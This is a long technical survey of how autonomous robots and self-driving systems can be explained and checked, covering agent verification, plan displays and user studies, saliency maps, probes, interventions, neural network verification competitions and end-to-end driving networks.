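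The team settled for a weaker property. If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that they have fallen in. AJPF proved this for both people, which is suspicious because a robot that finds two people in danger at once should sometimes have to let one fall. That choice never arose on this grid. The robot always started by moving to the same corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second, so the property didn't apply to that person. In physical trials of the earlier Python version, with small robots playing the people, the robot rescued at least one of the two in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The proof was correct, but someone who saw only the formula would have expected the robot to rescue people much more often.

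### Asking the rover why

A certifier may want to know about every possible run, but the rover's operator is more likely to ask about the turn it has just made. Luckcuck and colleagues designed their explainer to answer two kinds of question, illustrated by "why did you go to C instead of B?" and "why can't you go to X?" Their design sends all of the robot's information to the part of the software that contains the agent and the explainer. Other modules may exchange messages directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as this part receives the same information at the same time.

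To answer the question about C, the explainer follows the stored trace backwards. With the three rules above, the rover drove to C because the goal `visit(c)` triggered rule 1. Rule 2 had created that goal and dropped `visit(b)` because the agent believed `blocked(b)`, a belief that came from an obstacle in a message from perception. The words "instead of B" direct the explainer to the step that ruled B out. If the operator had asked only why the rover went to C, the answer "C was next on my list" would have been true but useless, since it doesn't explain why the rover skipped B.

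A trace can't explain why the rover won't go to X if the rover has never tried. In that case, the explainer gives the agent the goal of visiting X and lets it reason as usual, but without moving the wheels. Rule 1 fails because the agent believes `near_drum(x)`. The explainer uses this failed condition to answer that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

An engineer would have to modify the agent so that the explainer could start such a trial on demand. The trial would also have to undo its changes afterwards. If `visit(x)` stayed among the goals, the rover might set off for X as soon as somebody moved the drum.

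Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a nuclear inspector using trial runs to check that the rover won't choose to break a safety rule, possibly in simulation before the software is connected to the robot. Each trial checks one instruction under the agent's current beliefs, whereas AJPF checks every combination of inputs that the engineers have listed. But a trial run can use the rover's real map, while AJPF uses random inputs instead. If the inspector can see a drum next to location X and the rover reports that it is free to go there, the drum is missing from the map.

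Luckcuck and colleagues have only designed this and left building it to future work, so they have no results on whether operators would understand the answers or find them useful. Some of the parts already exist. The robot that simulates its actions near the hole is a precedent for the trial run, and other researchers have built agents that answer "why?" and "why not?" questions using debugging tools. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that such answers suit programmers better than operators.

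In two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, people often preferred explanations that gave the goal of an action ("to take a reading at C"). For some actions, it helped more to give the condition that made the action possible. In the larger study, the explanations people liked were also longer and more detailed, which may account for the preference. In an emergency, a long answer could be worse than a short one because the operator has to act while listening.

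### Watching the plan as it runs

A robot can also display its reasoning continuously, without being asked. ABOD3, a program from the University of Bath, draws a robot's plan as a branching diagram. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, describe how each part of the plan flashes when the robot calls it, glows according to how often the robot has called it recently, and then gradually dims. Viewers can hide the lower branches, so a visitor might see only the robot's main goals while a developer follows every step.

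A developer can use the display to find faults that are hard to see in a log. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two parts of a plan that keep triggering each other and interfering, or even cancelling each other out. The robot might just seem to hesitate, but both parts would stay lit on the display.

ABOD3 works with reactive plans, which are simpler than BDI agents. Each plan consists of a few drives, each with a priority and a condition that releases it, and a more urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. The Bath group's small tracked robot, R5, has six drives. Roam keeps it moving, Emergency Avoid makes it back away from a nearby obstacle, and Detect Human starts when a sensor picks up body heat. Other drives protect its motors, make it look where it is going and shut it down temporarily to save its battery. An observer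 who can see which drive is active knows part of the reason for a movement, but not the sensor reading that released the drive, unless the display also shows it.

Many robots, including those that run the standard ROS 2 navigation software, use behaviour trees, which suit the same kind of display. The robot works through the tree from the top many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". For the rover, one branch might be "drive to B", with "drive to C" next to it as a fallback. If the display colours each branch by its result, the operator can see that B failed and that the rover moved on to C. The tree doesn't normally contain an explicit goal or belief, so to find out why B failed, the operator has to look up the data that the branch was testing. A behaviour tree is easier to draw and follow than a set of BDI rules, but it records less of the reasoning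 in a form that an explainer could use.

### Do observers understand the robot better?

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested the ABOD3 display on people who had no training with the robot. In an online experiment, 45 participants watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. For about half of them, the video also showed the plan lighting up in time with the robot's movements. They then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know who had seen which video scored each participant's answers for accuracy, out of a total of 6.

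The second experiment used the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. Fifty-five adult visitors watched it for at least three minutes, with the display on for some periods and off for others.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, online | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, online | 68% | 74% |
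| Said they understood the robot's aim, in person | 50% | 89% |

Chance alone would produce differences in accuracy this large less than once in a hundred tries, and the two experiments gave very similar results. In his thesis, *Using other minds* (Wortham, 2018), Wortham also tested a version in which the robot says what it is doing, and ran tests online with larger and more international groups. Both the spoken and the visual versions significantly improved people's understanding.

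Even with the display, the average participant earned only a little over half the marks. Some people with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was building a 3D map, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. About two thirds of the online group without the display said they understood the robot's aim, yet the group's average score was below 2 out of 6.

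Participants may have understood the robot less well than their scores suggest. The display shows labels such as Detect Human, and the questionnaire asked what the robot's task was, so participants could have copied part of the answer from the screen. Wortham and colleagues didn't ask people to predict what the robot would do next, which would have been harder to read off a label. They also used a robot that was working properly. An operator in a waste store needs to notice when the rover is acting on incorrect information, and these experiments didn't test whether a display helps with that.

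Other effects were less consistent. In the online experiment, 65% of those who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't. In person, the difference was not statistically significant. The display didn't change how intelligent people thought the robot was in either experiment.

Understanding a robot is different from trusting it. Rotsidis and colleagues put the display in a phone app that overlays the plan on the camera's view of the robot, and tested it with 45 people. With the app, 17 out of 20 people said they would trust a robot like this at home, compared with 11 out of 20 without it. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about an 8% probability of a gap this large if the app made no difference. People with the app also found the robot friendlier and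 livelier, but were no more likely to feel safe near it.

The extra trust was not obviously a good thing, because both groups watched the same robot. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people about their privacy by showing that the robot had no camera or microphone to record them. That may be true of some participants, but at least one app user wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures".

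Theodorou and colleagues want people to have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on a robot for what it can do and know its limits. They describe a care robot that breaks down while its patients, unaware of the fault, keep depending on it. As evidence that information helps, they cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people used an automated aid that made mistakes. After seeing the aid fail, people distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might go wrong. But that explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more even when this was unwarranted, so the study also supports the concern that information can lead to too much trust.

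Results for other robots are also mixed. In some experiments transparency made little difference to whom people blamed for a failure or how competent they thought the robot was, and in others it gave them a worse opinion of the robot. *Robot transparency, trust and utility* reviews the literature and finds a complex relationship between these three properties, particularly outside industry. For the waste store, a more useful experiment would give the rover a false belief, such as that there is an obstacle in an empty aisle, and measure whether operators with the display notice the mistake sooner or accept the rover's explanation for the turn.

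## How can a learned module be inspected?

When the rover's agent drops waypoint B, an engineer can point to the rule responsible. But the perception module has only its weights, which are numbers set during training, and reading them doesn't explain why it reported an obstacle.

A network small enough to write out shows the problem. Suppose the rover's camera has only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right. Two neurons process them, and the network subtracts one result from the other to get an obstacle score $y$:

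$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the network's activations, and the rover reports an obstacle if $y$ is at least 0.2. Suppose also that both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6 whenever a pallet is in front of the camera.

### Why the weights don't explain the network

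In pallet images where the left pixel is brighter than the right, the left pixel has no influence on the output, even though it enters both neurons with a weight of 1 and so looks at least as important as the right one. Brightening it further raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change, so the formula reduces to $y = 2x_2 - 0.5$. If the right pixel is brighter, the first neuron switches off and both pixels count equally. This can't be seen from any single weight, and working it out takes some algebra for each combination of "on" and "off" neurons.

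Two neurons have at most four such combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, are tiny by current standards, but each has 300 neurons. That allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, each with its own formula, although many can never occur. A network's neurons also have no labels showing what they respond to, and some respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

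Inspectors therefore ask narrower questions, such as which pixels affected the output, whether the network contains a particular piece of information, what happens if an activation changes, or whether the output can ever leave a safe range.

### Marking the pixels that mattered

An attribution method takes the network, one image and one output, such as the obstacle score, and gives each pixel a number for its influence on that output. Engineers usually display the numbers as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, often plain black, to the real image $x$:

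$$E_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $S$ is the score, and the attributions $E_i$ for all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline.

A pallet image with $x_1 = 0.55$ and $x_2 = 0.45$ scores 0.4. The gradient is 0 for the left pixel and 2 for the right. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give $-0.275$ and $0.675$, so the left pixel seems to count against an obstacle. With a grey baseline of 0.4 for both pixels, they give 0 and 0.1, so the left pixel seems irrelevant, as it does from the gradient. All three calculations are correct, but they compare the image with different things, and heat maps are rarely labelled with the comparison used.

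A more basic worry is that a saliency map might not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing networks' learned weights with random ones. In Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, they did this in 17 steps, starting from the output end. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains the network should change a great deal, since a network with random weights recognises nothing.

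Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers. Its maps, and those of the related method Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, did change. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative values was scrambled almost at once. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird's shape shows through even if the gradient is noise.

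In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that has no training and makes no predictions. For the rover, a map that neatly outlines the pallet proves very little, because an edge detector would outline it too.

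Later work supports the warning but makes it less clear which methods pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The task probably matters because a photograph of a single object, such as a bird, contains little else for any method to highlight.

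The choice of similarity measure also matters. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high when randomisation starts at the output end, because some of the image's structure survives. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier with built-in maps. After all the weights were randomised, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the map passed when measured by the overlap between the most important tenth of the image patches, which was only about 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

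*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still be useless for the task. A direct check on a single image is to start from a blurred copy, restore the pixels in order of their supposed importance, and see whether the score rises quickly. However, a half-blurred image is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the blur. Covering parts of a recorded image, as suggested earlier, has the same problem, since the network may be reacting to the patch.

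To check heat maps against a known right answer, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used simple logic problems, where the information needed to solve each one is known exactly. Every method they analysed missed some of that information in at least one scenario. Heat maps can also be made deceptive on purpose. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to make its maps unreliable. A regulator who accepts heat maps from a manufacturer should therefore probably ask to make some of its own.

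Most of these tests used classifiers, which give one answer per image, while the rover needs a detector that reports several objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both of Adebayo's tests to detectors. An engineer can run them on the rover's own network in an afternoon, and should do so before trusting any saliency map of a phantom obstacle.

### Reading a concept from the activations

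A heat map marks a place in the image but doesn't show whether the network registered "pallet", "shadow" or "wet floor" there. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to detect a concept from the network's activations. Alain and Bengio popularised simple linear probes in 2016.

To build one for "wet floor", an engineer runs a few thousand labelled images through the perception network, half of them showing wet floors, and saves the activations $h$ from one layer. The network itself stays fixed. The engineer then trains weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

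$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for wet floors and close to 0 for dry ones, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. What comes out is the probe's accuracy on images it hasn't seen. If it is high, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

Probes can help explain why a perception module misses an obstacle. Suppose a pallet scored 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.5. If a probe on a middle layer identifies it as a pallet with high confidence, the information was present in that layer and the later layers used it poorly. If no probe at any layer can detect the pallet, the engineer should first check the camera, the lighting or the training images.

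But a network can contain information without using it, and the two-pixel network does exactly that. When the left pixel is the brighter one, this probe recovers its brightness perfectly:

$$x_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + 0.5}{2}$$

The left pixel has no effect on the score in these images. An inspector who found a probe with 100% accuracy would naturally but wrongly report that the network uses the left pixel. A real network, such as the rover's perception module, might likewise encode wet floors only because shiny patches affect its early layers, even though wet floors don't affect its output.

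The same probe fails on other images. If the left pixel is 0.45 and the right pixel is 0.55, the first neuron is off and the formula gives 0.50 for the left pixel, the average of the two. An engineer who had trained the probe only on images with a brighter left side would have no warning of this error.

A powerful probe can also learn the concept itself if the activations contain enough raw detail. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019, using language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its accuracy reflects its own ability to learn more than what the network represents. The choice of photographs can also mislead. If every wet floor in the rover's set was photographed near the loading door, the probe may be detecting the door instead of the wet floor.

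### Changing an activation and watching the output

An engineer can test whether the network uses a particular activation by intervening on it. The engineer gives the network an input, replaces the activation with a new value, runs the rest of the network from that point and compares the output with the original.

In the two-pixel network, the image with $x_1 = 0.55$ and $x_2 = 0.45$ gives $h_1 = 0.1$, $h_2 = 0.5$ and a score of 0.4. Setting $h_1$ to zero raises the score to 0.5, so the first neuron was lowering it. To test the probe's finding, the engineer raises both activations by 0.05. The probe's reading for the left pixel rises from 0.55 to 0.60, but the score stays at 0.4. The test shows that, at least for this image, the probe's reading can change without affecting the score, which the probe alone could not show.

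*Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau and colleagues, 2020) examines individual units on a realistic scale, in a network that classified photographs of scenes. Switching off the few units that mattered most for one category, such as ski resorts, sharply reduced the network's accuracy on that category. People could recognise what some of those units responded to, such as snow.

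Switching a unit off is crude, so engineers often copy an activation from another image instead. Suppose an engineer has one image of an aisle with a pallet and another of the same aisle empty. The engineer runs both through the network, then reruns the empty image, replacing one layer's activations for the middle of the picture with those from the pallet image. If the obstacle score jumps, those activations carry information the network uses to detect a pallet. Repeating this layer by layer shows where the decision forms. The same procedure could show whether the error on the shadow that scored 0.87 began with an edge, a texture or a later step that combined them. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on networks that control whole robots.

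An intervention is the most direct evidence of the three so far, but it can put the network into a state that no image would produce. Setting $h_1$ to 0.3 while $h_2$ stays at 0.5 lowers the score to 0.2, on the edge of a missed pallet. No pallet image would cause this near miss, because $h_1$ never exceeds 0.2 for such images, so their scores never fall below 0.3.

Backups cause the opposite error. If two neurons carry the same information and the network uses whichever value is larger, switching off either one changes nothing, so testing one neuron at a time makes both look unimportant. Testing pairs would catch this, but a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and some backups may involve three neurons. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence about a neuron's role than finding a large one.

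### Proving what the output can do

Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs, whereas attribution and interventions examine one image at a time and a probe's accuracy is an average over a sample. It requires the network's weights, a precise description of the allowed inputs and a property that the output should satisfy. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every allowed input, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit without an answer.

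For the two-pixel network, the question is whether every pallet image scores at least 0.2. There are infinitely many such images, so the verifier works with ranges. If both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then

$$-0.2 \le x_1 - x_2 \le 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le h_1 \le 0.2$$

$$0.3 \le x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 \le 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.3 \le h_2 \le 0.7$$

Interval bounds combine the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$, which gives a lower bound on the score of $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. This bound is sound, meaning that no pallet image can score below 0.1, but it is loose because the two extremes can't happen together. The smallest $h_2$ requires both pixels to be at 0.4, where $h_1$ is 0, and the largest $h_1$ requires pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, where $h_2$ is 0.5. The true minimum is 0.3. Since the bound of 0.1 is below the cut-off of 0.2, the verifier has to return "unknown", although the correct answer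 is yes.

A better method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the same pixels. Over this range, $h_1$ never rises above the straight line $0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Substituting that line into the score gives

$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.6 \ge 0.2$$

That is just enough. To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the problem into images where the left pixel is brighter and images where it isn't, and finds a minimum of 0.3 in both. Splitting always works in principle, but $n$ neurons that could be on or off may require $2^n$ cases, so good verifiers combine straight-line bounds with as few splits as possible.

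The winner of the latest annual competition for such tools, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 13 tools took part. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. These are its results on some of the networks closest to robotics, along with the largest network in the competition:

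| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Disproved | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based steering for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
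| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, general image classification | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of those 18 questions allow only a single pixel to change. On a set of much smaller image classifiers chosen to be hard, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions. The results for the traffic sign networks are more worrying. The best of these networks recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary testing, yet for most of the questions some small change to the pixels made the network misread the sign, and no tool proved any sign safe.

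Control networks are easier to verify. A controller may have only half a dozen inputs, each with a physical meaning such as speed or distance, so an engineer can check its behaviour in every situation within stated limits. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 within about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN also solved all 12 problems in another set, which test whether a controller stays safe everywhere in a bounded range of states. Robot builders can use verification too. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle whose developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the complete system in motion.

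The proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one of the leading tools, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Some errors would be hard to notice, because the organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, claimed to prove all 200 properties on two small vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. This test set deliberately excludes images with known counterexamples. ACT may have been better at these networks, or its claims may have been wrong. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

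### Why "detects every pedestrian" is hard to specify

A certifier doesn't much care about changes to single pixels. The property that matters for a driverless car is that it detects every pedestrian, which looks easy to write down:

$$\text{for every image } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow \text{the network reports a pedestrian in } x$$

A verifier needs $P(x)$, the statement that image $x$ shows a pedestrian, as a formula over pixel values, but nobody can write that formula. It would have to include people in wheelchairs, children half hidden by parked cars and a woman pushing a bicycle at night, and exclude posters, statues and the person pictured on the side of a bus. The problem disappeared in the two-pixel example only because pallets were assumed to produce brightness values between 0.4 and 0.6.

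Verifiers therefore check substitute properties. The usual one is that the network's answer stays the same when no pixel in a real photograph changes by more than a small amount. The competition included a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property required at least one of the detector's boxes to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 cases, and nobody disproved it for the other six.

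These proofs are close to the best evidence available that a detector will keep detecting an object it has already detected, but they don't show that it will detect every pedestrian. Each proof starts from an image on which the detector already succeeds. It doesn't apply to a new photograph, and it allows the detector to report any number of nonexistent objects alongside the real one.

Other substitutes describe changes that occur in practice. The indoor robot networks must give the same answer when the camera moves or turns slightly. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A rover driving at 0.3 metres per second covers that distance in about 30 millionths of a second, so a proof for one image stops applying long before the camera takes the next.

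A more ambitious approach puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the module. The generator takes a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to a car ahead and some settings for the surroundings, and draws the corresponding camera image. The verifier can then check every distance within a range without needing a description of the images. The aircraft steering network in the table works this way, which is why it has only four inputs. In a similar set of tests, where a network estimated the distance to a car in a generated image, α,β-CROWN disproved 12 of 21 properties. But the proofs and counterexamples apply only to images that the generator can draw. If it has never learned to draw a pedestrian with a bicycle, a proof about all the pedestrians it can draw doesn't cover that case. And when a property fails, the generator may have drawn the car at the wrong distance, so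 the fault isn't necessarily in the module under inspection.

Faster computers are therefore unlikely to remove the difference between proving things about perception and proving things about control. They would help with the nine open questions about traffic signs but wouldn't provide a definition of a pedestrian.

### Building networks that people can read

All four methods try to explain a network that nobody designed to be explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should instead build models they can read. An explanation that always agreed with a black box would amount to the same model and make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. In her example, a photograph of a husky produced almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse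 flute".

Rudin also disputed the claim that readable models are less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tabular data in which each variable has a clear meaning. For example, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. The case for a black box is weak when the inputs are already meaningful, as they are in some robots. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype system for robot-assisted triage in emergency departments, which applies rules written by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and patient details. Its designers chose rules so that doctors could check its reasoning, and a doctor still makes the final decision.

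Critics of Rudin's position have the stronger argument when the input is an image, because individual pixels don't correspond to named features. Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and show which ones match, such as two birds' heads that look alike. These networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones at telling bird species apart. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can measure similarity differently from the way people judge it. Compressing an image in a way that people barely notice could change which examples matched, so the explanation could mislead even though it was part of the model, as Rudin wanted.

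Another approach limits how the network may combine parts of the picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to let a person read off each patch's contribution. Its maps of these contributions change greatly when the researchers randomise its weights, so it passes the test that guided backpropagation failed. The maps make it clearer which patches provided the evidence for a pallet, but not what in those patches looked like a pallet.

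Small networks can be surprisingly good at control. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner and colleagues trained a controller to keep a car in its lane. Its design was inspired by the nervous system of a small worm, and it had 19 neurons, joined to one another and to 32 input features by 253 connections. They reported that it coped with noisy images better than much larger networks did. With so few neurons, an engineer can plot each one's activity during a bend and work out what it contributes.

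The 19 neurons do not, however, include the convolutional network that processed the camera images and produced the 32 features. The team used heat maps to see what that network responded to. The readable controller therefore depended on an unreadable perception module, much as the rover's agent does. Lane keeping is also a narrow task, with one steering command as the output and no decisions about pedestrians or junctions. Even a network of 19 neurons is not self-explanatory, since it took algebra to notice an irrelevant pixel in a network of two neurons.

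At present, a perception network has to give up a lot of accuracy to be verifiable, and this loss is easier to measure than any loss from making a network readable. Kaulen's benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained so that verifiers can prove things about them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of these networks classifies 83.5% correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66% stay correct when pixels change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, another network classifies 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% are proved to stay correct. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly, but almost none are proved to stay correct under such changes.

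London's argument about aspirin applies here, since a pedestrian would presumably prefer the detector that works better to the one that engineers understand. But the comparison should include what engineers can do with a readable model. Suppose a readable detector missed 3% of obstacles and a black box missed 2%, and the rover's governor stopped the wheels in 95% of the misses with either detector. Choosing the readable detector would raise collisions from 0.1% to 0.15% of encounters. To bring the rate back to 0.1%, engineers would have to use their understanding of the model to find and remove a third of its misses.

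## What can be inspected when one network replaces the modules?

The rover's perception module outputs a message that an engineer can check, such as "obstacle, 2 metres ahead, slightly to the left". An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such a message. It turns camera images and data such as speed and route directly into steering commands or a short path to follow, and everything in between is activations.

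Tesla's cars work this way. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (October 2025), the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single large network that no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries. The counterpart in general-purpose robots is the vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into the robot's movements.

### Why developers joined the modules

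Elluswamy said that Tesla's earlier, modular software was much easier to debug. The company replaced it anyway, partly because the interface between perception and planning lost information.

The rover has the same problem. Because of its cut-off at 0.5, the planner receives the same message for a pallet that scores 0.48 as for an empty aisle, although it could slow down if it received the score. Engineers could add the scores to the message, but the planner could also use the uncertainty in the pallet's position, or the fact that half of the pallet is hidden, and there would always be more to add. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for driving well.

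Errors also accumulate, because each module treats the previous one's output as correct. If four modules in a row are each right 98% of the time, with independent errors that no other module corrects, the whole chain is right only about 92% of the time.

Joint training is meant to reduce both problems. Suppose perception, with weights $\theta$, turns an image into some numbers $z$, the planner turns $z$ into an action $a$, and $L$ measures how bad that action is. The signal that adjusts the perception weights is then

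$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor measures how strongly the action depends on each number in $z$. Training therefore makes perception precise about a pallet in the rover's path but may leave it less precise about one behind it, whereas ordinary training on labelled pictures would count both errors equally. A cut-off at 0.5 would block this training signal, because moving a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the message. Developers therefore pass on the numbers without a cut-off, but the formula doesn't ensure that those numbers keep a meaning a person could read.

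Some decisions are also hard to write as rules. Elluswamy's example is a car that enters an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of using the oncoming lane, while a network can learn how to weigh the two from recordings of human drivers.

In *UniTeD* (2026), training a driving network's perception and planning together instead of separately raised its score by 2.8 points on PDMS, a 100-point scale for simulated driving that combines safety, progress and comfort. This is a useful benchmark gain, but it doesn't show how many crashes joint training would prevent on the road.

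The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash gave a label and a predicted path for the woman at each moment. A recording from an end-to-end network could contain the same images and speeds, but an inspector would lose the labels and predicted paths. An EU assessor also couldn't simulate a perception fault by replacing perception's output, because the network has no separate perception output.

Developers have restored some readable output by adding outputs such as objects and predicted paths, or by training networks to write down their reasoning before acting. Researchers have also inspected the networks' activations directly.

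### Objects and predicted paths

UniAD, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, kept most of the old modules' outputs inside one jointly trained network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan. Its parts exchange queries (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024), which are lists of numbers that the network learns to fill in. The network can decode a query into a box around a pedestrian or the path she will probably take, but the planner uses the queries, not the decoded boxes.

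A box therefore conveys only part of what the planner received. The query may also reflect which way the pedestrian is facing, and the planner may rely on that. UniAD was also tested only in open loop, where its plans were compared with recorded driving and had no effect on what happened next.

Some later designs weakened the connection between the readable outputs and the plan. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes ParaDrive as fully parallel, meaning that it runs its tasks side by side instead of in sequence. *OccVLA* (2025) presents a driving network that can produce a 3D map of occupied space for people to inspect, but can also skip the map while driving. The map is therefore not a necessary step towards the plan, even though the same network produces both.

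Waymo's current software keeps more of the modular structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large parts that Waymo trains end to end. An encoder combines camera, laser and radar data to detect objects, a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan a path. The parts exchange embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, as well as objects and road features in a form people can read. Engineers who know what was in a recorded scene can check whether the encoder detected it.

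A separate validation layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, much as the governor checks the rover's classifier. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer also uses AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning. RAIN wanted a governor that is easier to analyse than the module it checks, and Waymo's description doesn't make clear whether the validation layer meets that requirement.

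Tesla's network can produce similar outputs on request. Engineers can prompt it for occupied space, traffic lights or road boundaries, or ask in plain language why it made a decision. Elluswamy said that this helps people interpret the network and gives some guarantees about safety. But he also said that only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary", which makes the guarantees weaker than they sound. When the network marks a pedestrian in the right place, an engineer learns that the information was available, even if the car fails to brake. The engineer still can't tell whether the pedestrian was the reason if the car does brake.

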